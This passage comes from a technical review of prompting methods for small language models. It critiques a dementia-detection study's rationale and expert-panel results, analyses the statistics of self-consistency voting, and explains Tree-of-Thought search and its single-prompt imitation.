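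The last column also slightly overstates what a user could expect, because the user would not know in advance which source works best on new speakers. In validation, Llama 405B was the best source for all three models. With its rationales, Llama 8B scored 0.78 on the test set, Ministral scored about 0.68 (judging from the change the researchers report for voting) and Llama 3B scored at most 0.66. Choosing the source from the validation results would therefore have raised the score by 0.06 for Llama 8B but lowered it by about 0.05 for Ministral and at least 0.07 for Llama 3B.

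Taherinezhad and colleagues later suggested that the test set contains harder cases and that small models are more sensitive to such differences. The speakers' scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test of memory and other mental abilities, give this some support. Impaired speakers averaged 16.6 in the validation set and 18.9 in the test set, so those in the test set were less severely affected and probably harder to recognize. But a harder test set should also lower the models' scores without rationales, and those rose on the test set, from 0.64 to 0.73 for Llama 3B and from 0.61 to 0.73 for Ministral.

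A weak validation baseline could explain part of this. The gains for Llama 3B and Ministral come from prompts with 10 and 12 demonstrations, the numbers that worked best with rationales. If the baseline used the same numbers, plain demonstrations may have done better with a different number. But on the test set, the researchers used the number that had worked best for plain demonstrations.

The comparison for Llama 8B may understate the gain from rationales. Its test baseline of 0.72 came from demonstrations chosen for their similarity to the speaker being tested, whereas the rationale prompts used typical examples of each group. Typical examples without rationales did no better than 0.72, so the gain over matching examples would be at least 0.06. However, the instructions also differed. The direct prompt instructed the model to provide only a label, while the reasoning prompt introduced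 it as an "Alzheimer's Detection Assistant" and instructed it to look for signs of the disease. That wording alone might make a model answer "AD" more often.

### Results with votes and expert panels

Voting didn't improve on single answers in the validation set. At temperature 0 it left Llama 8B at 0.76, and lowered Llama 3B from 0.78 to 0.75 and Ministral from 0.77 to 0.74. At temperature 0.5 the answers varied more, but voting still didn't help.

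With voting at temperature 0, Llama 3B scored 0.72 on the test set, Llama 8B scored 0.76 and Ministral scored 0.67. At temperature 0.5, Ministral rose to 0.71 and both Llama models scored lower than at 0. Voting recovered most of the score Llama 3B had lost with rationales, but neither it nor Ministral reached the 0.73 that each had scored with plain demonstrations and a single short answer.

The expert panels produced larger changes. These are test scores without demonstrations.

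| Model | Direct prompt | Unspecified experts | Named specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Llama 8B | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Both 8-billion-parameter models improved with either panel, while Llama 3B got worse with either. As in the sarcasm results of Guo and colleagues, the gain was related to the starting score. The two models that improved started below 0.66, the score of a program that always answers "AD", and with named specialists they finished only slightly above it.

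A score can rise like this without any improvement in diagnosis. The counts in the next table are invented, but they reproduce Llama 8B's scores of 0.55 and 0.71 on a test set of this size.

| | Impaired speakers found (of 35) | Healthy speakers wrongly labeled "AD" (of 36) | Right answers (of 71) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 15 | 5 | 46 | 0.55 |
| Expert panel | 31 | 21 | 46 | 0.71 |

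In this example, the panel classifies no more speakers correctly than the direct prompt does, and only makes the model answer "AD" more often. The F1 score for healthy speakers would show this shift, but Taherinezhad and colleagues report it only for models that also processed the audio. One of those models, GPT-4o mini, had an F1 score of 0.70 for impaired speakers and 0.29 for healthy ones, so strong label bias does occur on this task.

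The direct baseline also depends heavily on wording. In *LLMCARE* (Zolnour, Azadmaleki and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers tested a different direct prompt on the same official test set, after trying several versions. With it, Llama 8B scored 0.69 and Ministral 0.67, against 0.55 and 0.57 in the panel experiment. Measured from the higher baselines, the named specialists added only about 0.02 to each model. The interval around Ministral's *LLMCARE* score extends almost 0.09 either way, more than three times that gain.

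Direct prompts can score far lower. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* describes a test by Balamurali and Chen on the same 71 recordings, in which the models could also answer "Unsure". ChatGPT-3.5 was 52% accurate, GPT-4 38% and Google's Bard 54%. GPT-4 answered "Unsure" for more than half of the speakers with Alzheimer's disease, which accounts for much of its low score. A reasoning method could show a large gain over such a prompt merely because it required the model to decide.

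### Conflicting figures

Several numbers in the dementia study are inconsistent. The abstract reports that rationales raised Llama 8B's test score from 0.72 to 0.76, but the main text gives a test score of 0.78 with rationales. The abstract's figures match the model's validation scores exactly, but they could also be the test scores for plain demonstrations (0.72) and after a vote (0.76).

With the expert panel, Llama 8B reaches 0.71, but its starting score is 0.65 in the abstract and 0.55 in the main text, so the gain is either 0.06 or 0.16. The changes printed beside the panel scores do not resolve this. The text lists the rise from 0.55 to 0.63 as 0.11 and the rise from 0.63 to 0.71 as 0.05, but both are 0.08. Both printed changes would be correct if the unspecified experts had scored 0.66 instead of 0.63. The abstract's 0.65 may be that same score, rounded differently, in which case the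 abstract compares two panels rather than a panel and direct prompting.

Llama 3B's figures are harder to correct. Its score fell from 0.73 to 0.59, a drop of 0.14, but the printed drop is 0.10. No set of scores fits all three printed changes: a drop of 0.10 with the unspecified experts, a gain of 0.09 from there with the named specialists, and a final score 0.05 below the baseline.

A journal version, *Large Language Model Adaptation Strategies in Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2026), appeared in March, seven months after the researchers submitted the paper. It has the same discrepancies, with 0.76 and 0.65 in the abstract but 0.78 and 0.55 in the main text. The main text also reports that voting at temperature 0 raised scores by 0.005 for Llama 3B and 0.05 for Llama 8B. Those gains imply that both models scored about 0.71 before the vote, but the single-answer results are at most 0.66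 for Llama 3B and 0.78 for Llama 8B.

The revision improved other parts of the study. The researchers repeated their fine-tuning runs with five random seeds and adjusted several of those scores. They did not repeat the runs with reasoning prompts, whose scores remain single figures without intervals. The calculations below use the scores in the main text.

### Sampling error with 71 speakers

Even if every figure were consistent, 71 speakers would be too few to measure gains of this size. If a model labels a share $p$ of $n$ speakers correctly, the approximate 95% interval for its accuracy is

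$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.75$ and $n = 71$, this gives a margin of 10 percentage points either way, from 65% to 85%. On the 50 validation speakers, the margin is 12 points. F1 has a similar margin: about 0.12 either way, by a standard approximation, for a model with an F1 of 0.72 on this test set.

To see how few people lie behind the headline gain, it helps to write F1 in counts. Let TP be the number of impaired speakers found, FN the number missed and FP the number of healthy speakers wrongly labeled "AD". Then

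$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

A model that finds 26 of the 35 impaired speakers and mislabels 11 healthy ones has an F1 of 52/72, or 0.72. If it finds one more impaired speaker and mislabels two fewer healthy ones, its F1 is 54/71, or 0.76. So three changed answers are enough to produce the abstract's result. If a fourth answer changes and the model finds another impaired speaker, its F1 rises to 0.78.

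These margins overstate the uncertainty of the gain itself, because both prompts are tested on the same speakers, and an unusually hard group would lower both scores. That uncertainty depends on how many answers change and in which direction. Suppose rationales change four answers, all from wrong to right. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would still go the same way one time in eight. In practice, a new prompt usually corrects some answers and spoils others. If it corrects seven and spoils three, accuracy rises by 5.6 points, with a 95% margin of almost 9 points either way.

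The sample is too small to determine whether Llama 8B's gain was due to chance. Dwivedi and Soni estimate that detecting a gain of this size would require about ten times as many speakers.

### Choosing the best of many configurations

The study also tried 18 rationale prompts on each small model using the validation set, combining three sources of rationales with six possible numbers of demonstrations. The votes added 12 more settings, and the expert panels added two.

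The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the true accuracy of the prompt that produced it. Suppose all 18 rationale prompts had a true accuracy of 70%. With 50 speakers, each measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 6.5 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 18 scores would average about 82%. They are not independent, because all the prompts are tested on the same speakers, but even with a correlation of 0.5, the best score would average about 78%. That eight-point excess would disappear on new speakers.

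Selection could account for a good part of the validation gains of 0.14 and 0.16, though probably not all, and a poorly chosen baseline could account for some of the rest. Selection would also explain why the gains of Llama 3B and Ministral vanished on the test set. The researchers used the test set correctly by fixing the number of demonstrations beforehand, and they advise caution about gains from particular rationale sources.

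The test-set comparison also involves some selection. The table above reports the best test score among three rationale sources and the best among four ways of choosing plain demonstrations, so these two advantages roughly cancel out.

The abstract also names only Llama 8B, the one model of the three whose test score rose with rationales. Suppose that rationales had no real effect and that ten answers changed at random in each model, with each change equally likely to be for better or worse. The chance that at least seven of the ten would change for the better is 17% for a single model, and about 43% for at least one of the three if the models are treated as independent. A reader who sees only the Llama 8B result can't account for the other two models.

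### What rationales add when the teacher knows the label

The teacher, Llama 405B, already knew the label when it wrote each rationale, and a model can justify a label without being able to predict it, as Ye and Durrett saw with InstructGPT. Most transcripts in this task contain some hesitations and some coherent sentences, so Llama 405B could find support for either label. Its rationales therefore do not show that it could have diagnosed the speakers itself.

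Wang, Rezaii and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Need Reasoning to Classify Dementia from Speech?*, show how thoroughly such text can reveal the label. They gave Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash transcripts and their correct labels and told it to explain each label without naming it. They then trained a classifier on these rationales, using the internal representations of a 7-billion-parameter model. This classifier separated impaired from unimpaired speakers perfectly, with an AUC of 100%. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen impaired speaker higher than a randomly chosen unimpaired one. The best classifier they trained without rationales reached 96.6% on the same data.

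The researchers ran this test to check that the rationales agreed with the labels. It also shows that a high score on label-informed rationales is little evidence of how well a model would diagnose a new patient, who has no such rationale. The leaked label does no direct harm in a few-shot prompt, since each demonstration displays its label anyway. But the small model has seen reasons that someone selected to fit a known answer, and for a new patient it must produce reasons before it knows the answer. If its first impression is wrong, it can imitate the same style in support of the wrong label.

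Taherinezhad and colleagues' procedure required a labeled transcript for every rationale. This also limits the cost savings they suggest from using teacher-generated reasoning in place of manually labeled examples.

*MMSE-Calibrated Few-Shot Prompting for Alzheimer's Detection* (Sweidan, El-Yacoubi and Semmar, 2025) tested label-informed rationales on another set of Cookie Theft descriptions. The set came from the same parent collection and had 108 training speakers and 48 test speakers. OpenAI's GPT-5 received the picture and each training speaker's transcript, correct label and MMSE score, then wrote a short comment and a probability of Alzheimer's disease. The researchers put these examples into prompts for Mistral 7B, an open-weight model. Its accuracy was 0.82 with 38 examples, 19 from each group, and 0.54 with none.

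Much of this seemingly large gain may come from the examples themselves. Sweidan and colleagues did not run the same model with 38 plain examples, but a slightly older version of Mistral 7B reached an accuracy of 0.76 with 28 examples and no comments from GPT-5. Accuracy rose to 0.82 when each of those examples also included a probability of Alzheimer's disease, calculated from the label and the MMSE score by a fixed formula. A single number per example thus did as well as a written reason. The rise from 0.76 to 0.82 amounts to about three of the 48 speakers, so this study has the same problem of scale.

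Sweidan and colleagues recommend including GPT-5's comments in the examples mainly because Mistral 7B then explains its labels. When the examples contained no reasons, the model often gave none, even though the prompt requested them. With the comments, it gave a brief reason each time, which a clinician can read and question. These reasons may be useful in practice whether or not they improve the labels.

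### Comparing small and large models

The dementia study has no reasoning scores for Llama 70B, Llama 405B or GPT-4o, so its claim that reasoning "primarily benefited smaller models" remains untested. The large models may also have had room to improve. In *LLMCARE*, GPT-4o and Llama 70B both scored about 0.73 on the same test speakers with a direct prompt and no examples. With well-chosen demonstrations in the dementia study, they reached 0.81 and 0.79. Between the same two conditions, Llama 8B rose from 0.69 to 0.72 and Ministral from 0.67 to 0.73. The comparison is rough because the two papers' prompts differ in wording as well as in examples, but it suggests that large models respond to a better prompt at least as much as small ones do, so reasoning prompts might have helped them too.

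Of the models tested, the smallest benefited least. Llama 3B performed worse with rationales and with both panels, while Llama 8B improved with all of them. Taherinezhad and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may lack the capacity for sustained multi-step reasoning. They conclude that expert prompts can improve "large model performance", by which they must mean the two models with 8 billion parameters. The pattern of larger models benefiting more is closer to the findings of Wei and colleagues in 2022 than to the headline claim in the abstract, but it is only a hint because it rests on one model with 3 billion parameters and two with 8 billion.

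For someone choosing a model, the remaining gap between small and large models may matter more than the gain from rationales. Llama 8B's best score with rationales was 0.78, close to the 0.79 to 0.81 that the large models scored without them. If that result held up, a local model would be a reasonable substitute for this task. Fine-tuning worked better than rationales for the Llama models, with scores of 0.83 for Llama 3B and 0.81 for Llama 8B in the journal version, but fine-tuned Ministral reached only 0.77.

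### Llama 8B and the specialist roles

The evidence that rationales help Llama 8B is stronger than its test score alone would suggest, because its other results also favor them. Rationales raised its score on the validation speakers, and its score on the test speakers was still above its plain baseline after a vote. The journal version adds a second collection, from Delaware, with 205 speakers who either had mild cognitive impairment or were healthy. Each speaker performed several speaking tasks, and the researchers took the majority label across them. On the 41 test speakers, Llama 8B scored 0.74 with four plain demonstrations and 0.75 with ten demonstrations and rationales from Llama 405B.

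The researchers take the Delaware result as support for rationales, but a difference of 0.01 is smaller than the change one speaker's label would normally make. The result is better described as no visible loss on a harder task. Together, the results make rationales worth trying with a model like Llama 8B, provided the user checks them against plain demonstrations on a new set of speakers. They don't support the same advice for Llama 3B or Ministral.

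The advantage of named specialists over unspecified experts is more consistent. All three models scored higher with the specialists, by 0.09 for Llama 3B, 0.03 for Ministral and either 0.05 or 0.08 for Llama 8B. The models differ in size and maker, but they all labeled the same 71 speakers, so a few unusual transcripts could have affected all three comparisons.

It isn't clear that the job titles made the difference. The unspecified prompt described three "brilliant, logical experts" who talk until they agree. The specialist prompt listed what each expert should examine, including vocabulary, sentence structure, coherence and story organization, and required a separate written assessment from each expert before the consensus label. The model had to work through a checklist of relevant features, which could help without any mention of professions. The speech-language pathologist was also supposed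 to judge articulation and the melody of speech, which can't be done properly from a written transcript. Testing a prompt with the same checklist but no experts would show whether the roles add anything.

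## Self-consistency: what voting can and cannot correct

Self-consistency, the vote over several reasoned answers, can correct errors that change between runs, but not errors that the model repeats. Whether small models gain more than large ones from voting therefore depends on how many of their errors change between runs, and on whether the correct label usually gets the most votes when their answers vary. In the dementia study, voting over five runs mostly failed to improve on single answers.

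### The procedure

The user first sets the temperature. At a temperature of 0, extra runs should add nothing, while at higher temperatures each run is more likely to be wrong. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) reports that the best temperature is often near 1.0 with many samples and lower with few. Temperature may matter less in classification. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models can spot contradictions in documents, reports similar classification performance at 0.5 and 1.0.

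The user has to decide how to handle outputs in which the parser finds no readable label. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drops them before counting, so a five-run vote may include only four labels.

Voting also needs a rule for ties. Five readable votes can't tie between two labels but can split 2–2–1 among three. Bahuguna takes the tied answer that comes first alphabetically, while Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, takes the one that appeared first. An alphabetical rule is harmless when the answers are numbers, but in classification it would favor the same label in every tie.

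### Results from 2022

Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency on UL2 (20 billion parameters), LaMDA (137 billion), two versions of GPT-3 (175 billion) and PaLM (540 billion). All were above the 10-billion limit for a small model. They drew 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 and averaged the results over ten repetitions. Their baseline was a single chain-of-thought answer without random sampling, so the changes in this table measure the effect of adding voting to reasoning. The last column is UL2's gain minus PaLM's.

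| Task | UL2, one answer → vote | PaLM, one answer → vote | Difference in gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 4.1 → 7.3 | 56.5 → 74.4 | −14.7 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 53.3 → 54.9 | 75.3 → 81.6 | −4.7 |
| Coin flips (yes or no) | 50.4 → 50.5 | 88.2 → 91.2 | −2.9 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 51.4 → 55.7 | 79.0 → 80.7 | +2.6 |
| ARC-Easy (multiple-choice science) | 61.6 → 69.8 | 95.3 → 96.4 | +7.1 |

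UL2 gained more than PaLM on the two multiple-choice tests, where UL2 did much better than guessing and PaLM had less room to improve. On coin flips UL2 was guessing, so the majority answer from 40 samples was no more likely to be right than a single answer. On GSM8K it was so rarely right that the correct answer seldom had enough votes to win. Wang and colleagues also compared LaMDA models of different sizes on GSM8K and found that the smaller models gained less.

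"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" reports results on the tasks closest to text classification only for PaLM. Those tasks are e-SNLI, ANLI and RTE, in which the model judges whether one sentence implies another, and BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions.

| Task | Direct prompting | One chain of thought | Vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 85.8 | 81.0 | 88.4 |
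| RTE | 84.8 | 79.1 | 86.3 |
| ANLI, first round | 69.1 | 68.8 | 78.5 |
| BoolQ | 71.3 | 74.2 | 78.4 |

On e-SNLI and RTE, a single chain of thought lowered accuracy by about 5 points compared with direct prompting. Voting recovered that loss and raised accuracy above direct prompting by 2.6 points on e-SNLI and 1.5 points on RTE. So most of the apparent benefit of voting on these two tasks came from undoing errors that the written reasoning had introduced. A study that compared voting only with a single chain of thought would report gains of about 7 points without showing that most of the gain offset an earlier loss.

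### The arithmetic of a five-way vote

Suppose there are two labels and each run has the same chance $p$ of being right, independently of the others. The majority of five is right if three, four or five runs are right. There are ten ways to choose which three runs are right and five ways to choose which four, so the majority's chance is

$$P_5 = 10\,p^3(1-p)^2 + 5\,p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

For $p = 0.70$ the three terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to 0.837.

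| Chance that one run is right | Chance that the majority of five is right | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.407 | −0.043 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.593 | +0.043 |
| 0.70 | 0.837 | +0.137 |
| 0.90 | 0.991 | +0.091 |

This is a case of Condorcet's jury theorem. As the number of votes grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 if $p$ is above one half and 0 if it is below. The gain from five votes is largest, at almost 15 points, when $p$ is about 0.76. Accuracy rises slowly with more votes when $p$ is just above one half, so a model that is right 55% of the time would need about 95 votes to reach 83.7%.

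### Stable and unstable errors

The formula assumes that every text is equally hard for the model. Suppose two models both average 70% accuracy. One has a 70% chance of being right on every text, so a majority vote over five answers raises its accuracy to 83.7%. The other is always right on 70 texts out of 100 and always wrong on the other 30. Its five answers to each text never differ, so voting leaves its accuracy at 70%.

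It takes repeated runs to tell these two models apart. The first model's five answers would all agree on only 17% of texts, while the second's would agree on every text. Unanimous answers are therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless the user knows how often the model repeats its errors.

Real models fall in between. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of stock-market predictions from three different models, represents these cases with a correlation between voters' errors. The same mathematics applies to repeated runs of one model when some texts are harder for it than others. With $p = 0.70$ and three votes, accuracy is 78.4% if errors are uncorrelated and 70% if the correlation is 1. At a correlation of 0.5, the study's mathematical model gives 71.4%, so most of the benefit is gone.

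Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Strategic Self-Consistency*, define the vote as an estimate of the model's most likely answer. There is therefore little point in voting on labels that the model gives without reasoning, because if the label is one token, a single run at temperature 0 already returns the most likely one. With reasoning, a single run follows only one line of thought, which may not lead to the label that most lines support.

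The same definition shows why voting can't remove label bias. If a model's most frequent answer for a text is the wrong label, more votes make that label more likely to win. In the following invented example, a model labels 100 ironic and 100 sincere messages and outputs "not ironic" too often.

| | One run | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| Ironic messages labeled correctly | 40% | 32% |
| Sincere messages labeled correctly | 80% | 94% |
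| Accuracy | 60% | 63% |
| F1 for "ironic" | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Accuracy rises by 3 points, but the model detects fewer ironic messages. Macro-F1 barely changes, from 0.58 to 0.59. A study that reported only accuracy would record a gain even though the label bias worsened.

Voting corrects more errors when there are many possible wrong answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the correct answer can win the vote even when a model is wrong on most runs, if its wrong answers differ. Suppose each run is right 40% of the time. If every wrong answer is different, as may happen with numbers in a math problem, and the program breaks ties at random, a vote over five runs is right 71% of the time. If there is only one possible wrong label, the vote is right 32% of the time. Gains from voting on math problems are therefore a poor guide to gains on two-label classification.

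### What this predicts about model size

In two-label classification, voting should help a small model more than a large one if the small model's answers vary between runs but are right more than half the time on most texts, while the large model already gives the same label each time. Voting should make the small model less accurate if its answers vary and are usually wrong. If the small model is only guessing, as UL2 did on coin flips, voting should not help it, and a large model with some skill may gain more.

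Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for the first part of this prediction in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. For each wrong answer they drew 15 more samples, and counted the error as stable only if all 15 had the same meaning as the original. Larger models made markedly fewer unstable errors, but about as many stable errors or slightly more.

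So a larger share of a small model's errors is unstable, but a vote won't necessarily correct them. Tan and colleagues classed an error as unstable if even one of the 15 answers differed, so the other 14 could all repeat the same error.

### Voting gains by model size

The most direct test is *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026), which compares three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 150 questions from each of two math tests. The table shows the gain, in percentage points, from replacing one random sample with a vote over 16 samples.

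| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +10.8 | +11.7 |
| 3 billion | +4.6 | +13.6 |
| 7 billion | +3.3 | +6.5 |

The 7-billion-parameter model gained the least on both tests, as predicted. On MATH-500, the harder test, the 3-billion model gained slightly more than the smallest, but with 150 questions a 2-point difference could easily be chance. All three models are small by the definition used here, so these results don't show how much a 70-billion-parameter model would gain.

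Even smaller models gained less. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B, each at 16 and 4 bits per parameter, on 200 problems from each of the same two benchmarks. Voting over five answers raised accuracy by 1.5 to 7 points in seven of the eight combinations of model, precision and benchmark, and lowered it by 3 points in the other. These figures aren't directly comparable with Mirzaei's, because Yang and colleagues used fewer votes and a baseline without random sampling, which is often harder to beat. But they fit the idea that a model can be too weak to benefit much from voting.

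Voting can improve large models substantially. Mehta tested four commercial or large open-weight models on 100 GSM8K problems. With five votes, GPT-5.2 rose from 78% to 90% and Gemini 3 Flash from 81% to 86%, while Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 78% to 74.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2 started at 98% and had almost no room to improve.

GPT-5.2's 12-point gain is larger than any of the GSM8K gains in Mirzaei's study, which counts against a simple rule that small models benefit more. However, 78% is surprisingly low for GPT-5.2 and Claude on school math. Mehta's parser took the last number in the output when it found no clearly marked answer, so some errors may have come from label extraction. Voting can correct those errors if they vary between runs. Claude's 74.3% also needs caution, because a score on exactly 100 problems marked right or wrong would be a whole percentage.

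### Votes that make answers worse

Even when voting raises average accuracy, it can spoil many right answers. Yang and colleagues found that five votes turned a right answer into a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of problems. For the 4-bit Qwen model on MATH-500, the vote corrected 8 of 200 answers and spoiled 14, which lowered accuracy from 12.5% to 9.5%. If each of those 22 changes were equally likely to go either way, a loss at least this large would occur about one time in seven, so this one could be chance.

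In 80% to 90% of the spoiled cases, the winning answer had no more than two of the five votes. The right answer was often among the samples but lost the vote. Running the models at 4 bits made their answers vary more, which is a concern for anyone who compresses a small model to fit on a laptop and relies on voting.

Bahuguna drew 64 samples from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B on each of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options. Voting reduced the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on a minority of questions were much larger than the losses on others.

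If a model answers a hard question correctly on 10% of runs, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by at most 10 percentage points. If it is right on 45% of runs and its other answers are spread across three wrong options, voting can raise its accuracy by up to 55 points. Whether voting helps on average depends on how many questions of each kind there are.

Agreement was also a poor sign of accuracy. On questions where at least three quarters of the samples agreed, Qwen's majority answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues had found that agreement correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, so its reliability evidently depends on the task and the model.

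### Shared errors in classification

On classification tasks, the best evidence about stable errors comes from votes among different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine large models judge whether one sentence implied, contradicted or was neutral toward another. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while the best single model scored 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine models with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%.

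All nine models were wrong on 51 items, and on about half of these they answered "contradiction". Even a vote among models from seven developers therefore did not remove label bias. A vote among repeated runs of one model would probably correct even less of it, because the runs all share that model's preferences. People also disagreed on some of the items, however, so not every departure from the majority human label is a clear mistake.

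Changing the prompt between votes may help a little. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), one model classified speakers at council meetings from three kinds of input, with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. A majority vote of the three reached 87.7%, but would have reached about 94% if their errors had been independent.

Simple repetition has produced mixed results in classification. *Rating Roulette* (2025) used models to judge other models' outputs, and a majority of three runs agreed with human judgments more often than an average single run did. But Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert (2026), in *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4o-mini performed below its baseline with voting on movie-review sentiment. They used a temperature of 0.2, which leaves little of the variation between runs that voting depends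 on.

### Cost and early stopping

Voting multiplies the amount of text the model writes. Mirzaei gives 300 tokens as an example length for one chain of thought, so five samples would take 1,500 tokens and 40 would take 12,000. A direct answer may need only five tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 samples, which gave most of the gain in their experiments.

Self-consistency improves accuracy little for the extra computation when a model is already accurate. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 from 98% to 99.6% with 15 samples, using about 15 times as many tokens. Loo had a second model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so the result is only a rough guide to plain voting.

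The easiest way to use fewer runs is to stop once the remaining ones can't change the result. In a five-run vote between two labels, that happens as soon as three answers match. If each run is right 70% of the time, stopping early takes 3.9 runs on average instead of 5 and always returns the same label as the full vote.

Other rules stop when the leading answer is probably the model's favorite. Adaptive-Consistency, a method from 2023, compares the counts of the two most common answers, $s_1$ and $s_2$. It treats every possible split between them as equally likely beforehand, then calculates the probability that the leader is truly the more common one:

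$$\frac{\int_{1/2}^{1} q^{s_1}(1-q)^{s_2}\,dq}{\int_{0}^{1} q^{s_1}(1-q)^{s_2}\,dq} \ge \gamma$$

Here $q$ is the leader's unknown share of the two answers and $\gamma$ is the confidence the user requires. After three identical answers the probability is 93.75%, and after four it is 96.9%, so with $\gamma = 0.95$ the program stops at four. Qiu and colleagues also describe a stricter rule, PPR-1v1, which guarantees a limit on the chance of naming the wrong favorite. With two labels and a 5% limit, it needs eight identical answers. Loo reports that Adaptive-Consistency used up to 7.9 times fewer samples than a fixed vote and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy.

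These rules save computation but don't correct stable errors. They stop soonest when the model keeps giving the same answer, whether it is right or wrong. Bahuguna tested a similar rule, which accepted the majority answer from eight samples if at least 75% agreed and otherwise took a vote of 64. With Qwen, the rule scored 36.8% using an average of 40 samples per question, compared with 36.9% for always using 64.

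Yang and colleagues tested a program that decides whether to run a vote. It first generated one answer without random sampling, then used the model's token probabilities, in most cases together with features of the prompt such as its length, to decide whether to generate more. It skipped 45% to 99% of the votes and cut computation by 36% to 79%. It kept about 98% of the accuracy of always voting, but the margins of error were wide, and for one model the true figure could be as low as 76%. They tested it only on math, so a user would need to check it on labeled texts before relying on it for classification.

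## Tree-of-Thought: real search and its one-prompt imitation

Tree-of-Thought search drops weak lines of reasoning before they are complete, while voting compares only finished answers. The one-prompt expert panel is often also called Tree-of-Thought but involves no search, so good results for the search are not evidence for the panel. The distinction matters here because StyleBench, which compared 15 models of very different sizes, tested only the panel.

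### How the search works

Yao and colleagues demonstrated the search on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24.

The user first decides what counts as one step, or "thought", which in this game is one equation. Yao and colleagues advise making a thought small enough for the model to generate several different ones, and big enough for it to evaluate whether each is likely to lead to a solution.

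The model can propose thoughts by answering the same prompt several times, which suits long thoughts such as a paragraph, or by listing several candidates in one output, which avoids duplicates when thoughts are short. It then scores the partial solutions, either by rating each one separately, for example as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", or by comparing them all and picking the most promising. If the first equation is 4 + 9 = 13, the numbers left are 10, 13 and 13, which can't make 24, so the model should rate this step "impossible".

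The program also needs a search order. Breadth-first search extends each partial solution by one step, keeps a fixed number of the best results and discards the rest. Depth-first search follows the most promising partial solution as far as it can. When a score falls below a threshold, the program backtracks, returning to the previous step and trying the next candidate.

In May 2023, Yao and colleagues ran breadth-first search with GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard puzzles. Direct prompting solved 7.3% of them, a single chain of thought 4.0% and a vote over 100 chains 9.0%. The search solved 45% when the program kept one partial solution after each step, and 74% when it kept five. If someone who knew the solutions had picked the best of 100 chains for each puzzle, the success rate would have been 49%, still below the search's 74%. About 60% of single chains had already failed after their first equation,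 and a search can drop such a start before building on it.

### Counting the model calls

If the model proposes three thoughts from each partial solution, and the program keeps the best three after each of the two rounds that precede the answer, the tree has breadth 3 and depth 2.

| Stage | Calls to propose | Calls to score |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: three thoughts from the original text | 1 | 3 |
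| Round 2: three thoughts from each of three survivors | 3 | 9 |
| Final answer | 1 | 0 |

The total is 17 calls for one text. It rises to 25 if the model writes each candidate in a separate call, and to 41 if it lists candidates together but rates each one three times, as in the Game of 24 experiment. It falls to 7 if the model compares the candidates once per round instead of rating them separately. Depth-first search could reach its first answer in 5 calls if every early candidate scored well, or take 25 if the program pruned nothing and completed every branch.

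*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the computation needed to run a model as two operations per parameter for each token processed. If each of the 17 calls reads 200 tokens and writes 50, the search takes about 68 trillion operations with an 8-billion-parameter model. A 70-billion-parameter model that reads the same 200 tokens once and returns a five-token label takes about 29 trillion. Reusing stored computation for the repeated text would reduce the search's total, but for a user with access to both models, searching with the small one may still not save any computation.

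### The one-prompt version

Hulbert introduced the single prompt in 2023 in *Using Tree-of-Thought Prompting to boost ChatGPT's reasoning*. According to the project's description, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, the published methods seemed to require a program that calls the model many times, whereas chain-of-thought takes one sentence typed into ChatGPT. Hulbert therefore wrote a prompt that begins "Imagine three different experts are answering this question." Each expert writes down one step and shares it with the group before they all go on to the next, and an expert who notices a mistake leaves.

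The model writes this discussion in one output, from left to right. The second expert's step follows the first expert's in the same text, so it isn't an independent attempt. The model can write that an expert has left, but the abandoned idea stays in the text and can still influence the answer. The model isn't forced to drop a branch based on an outside score, and all three experts share one length limit.

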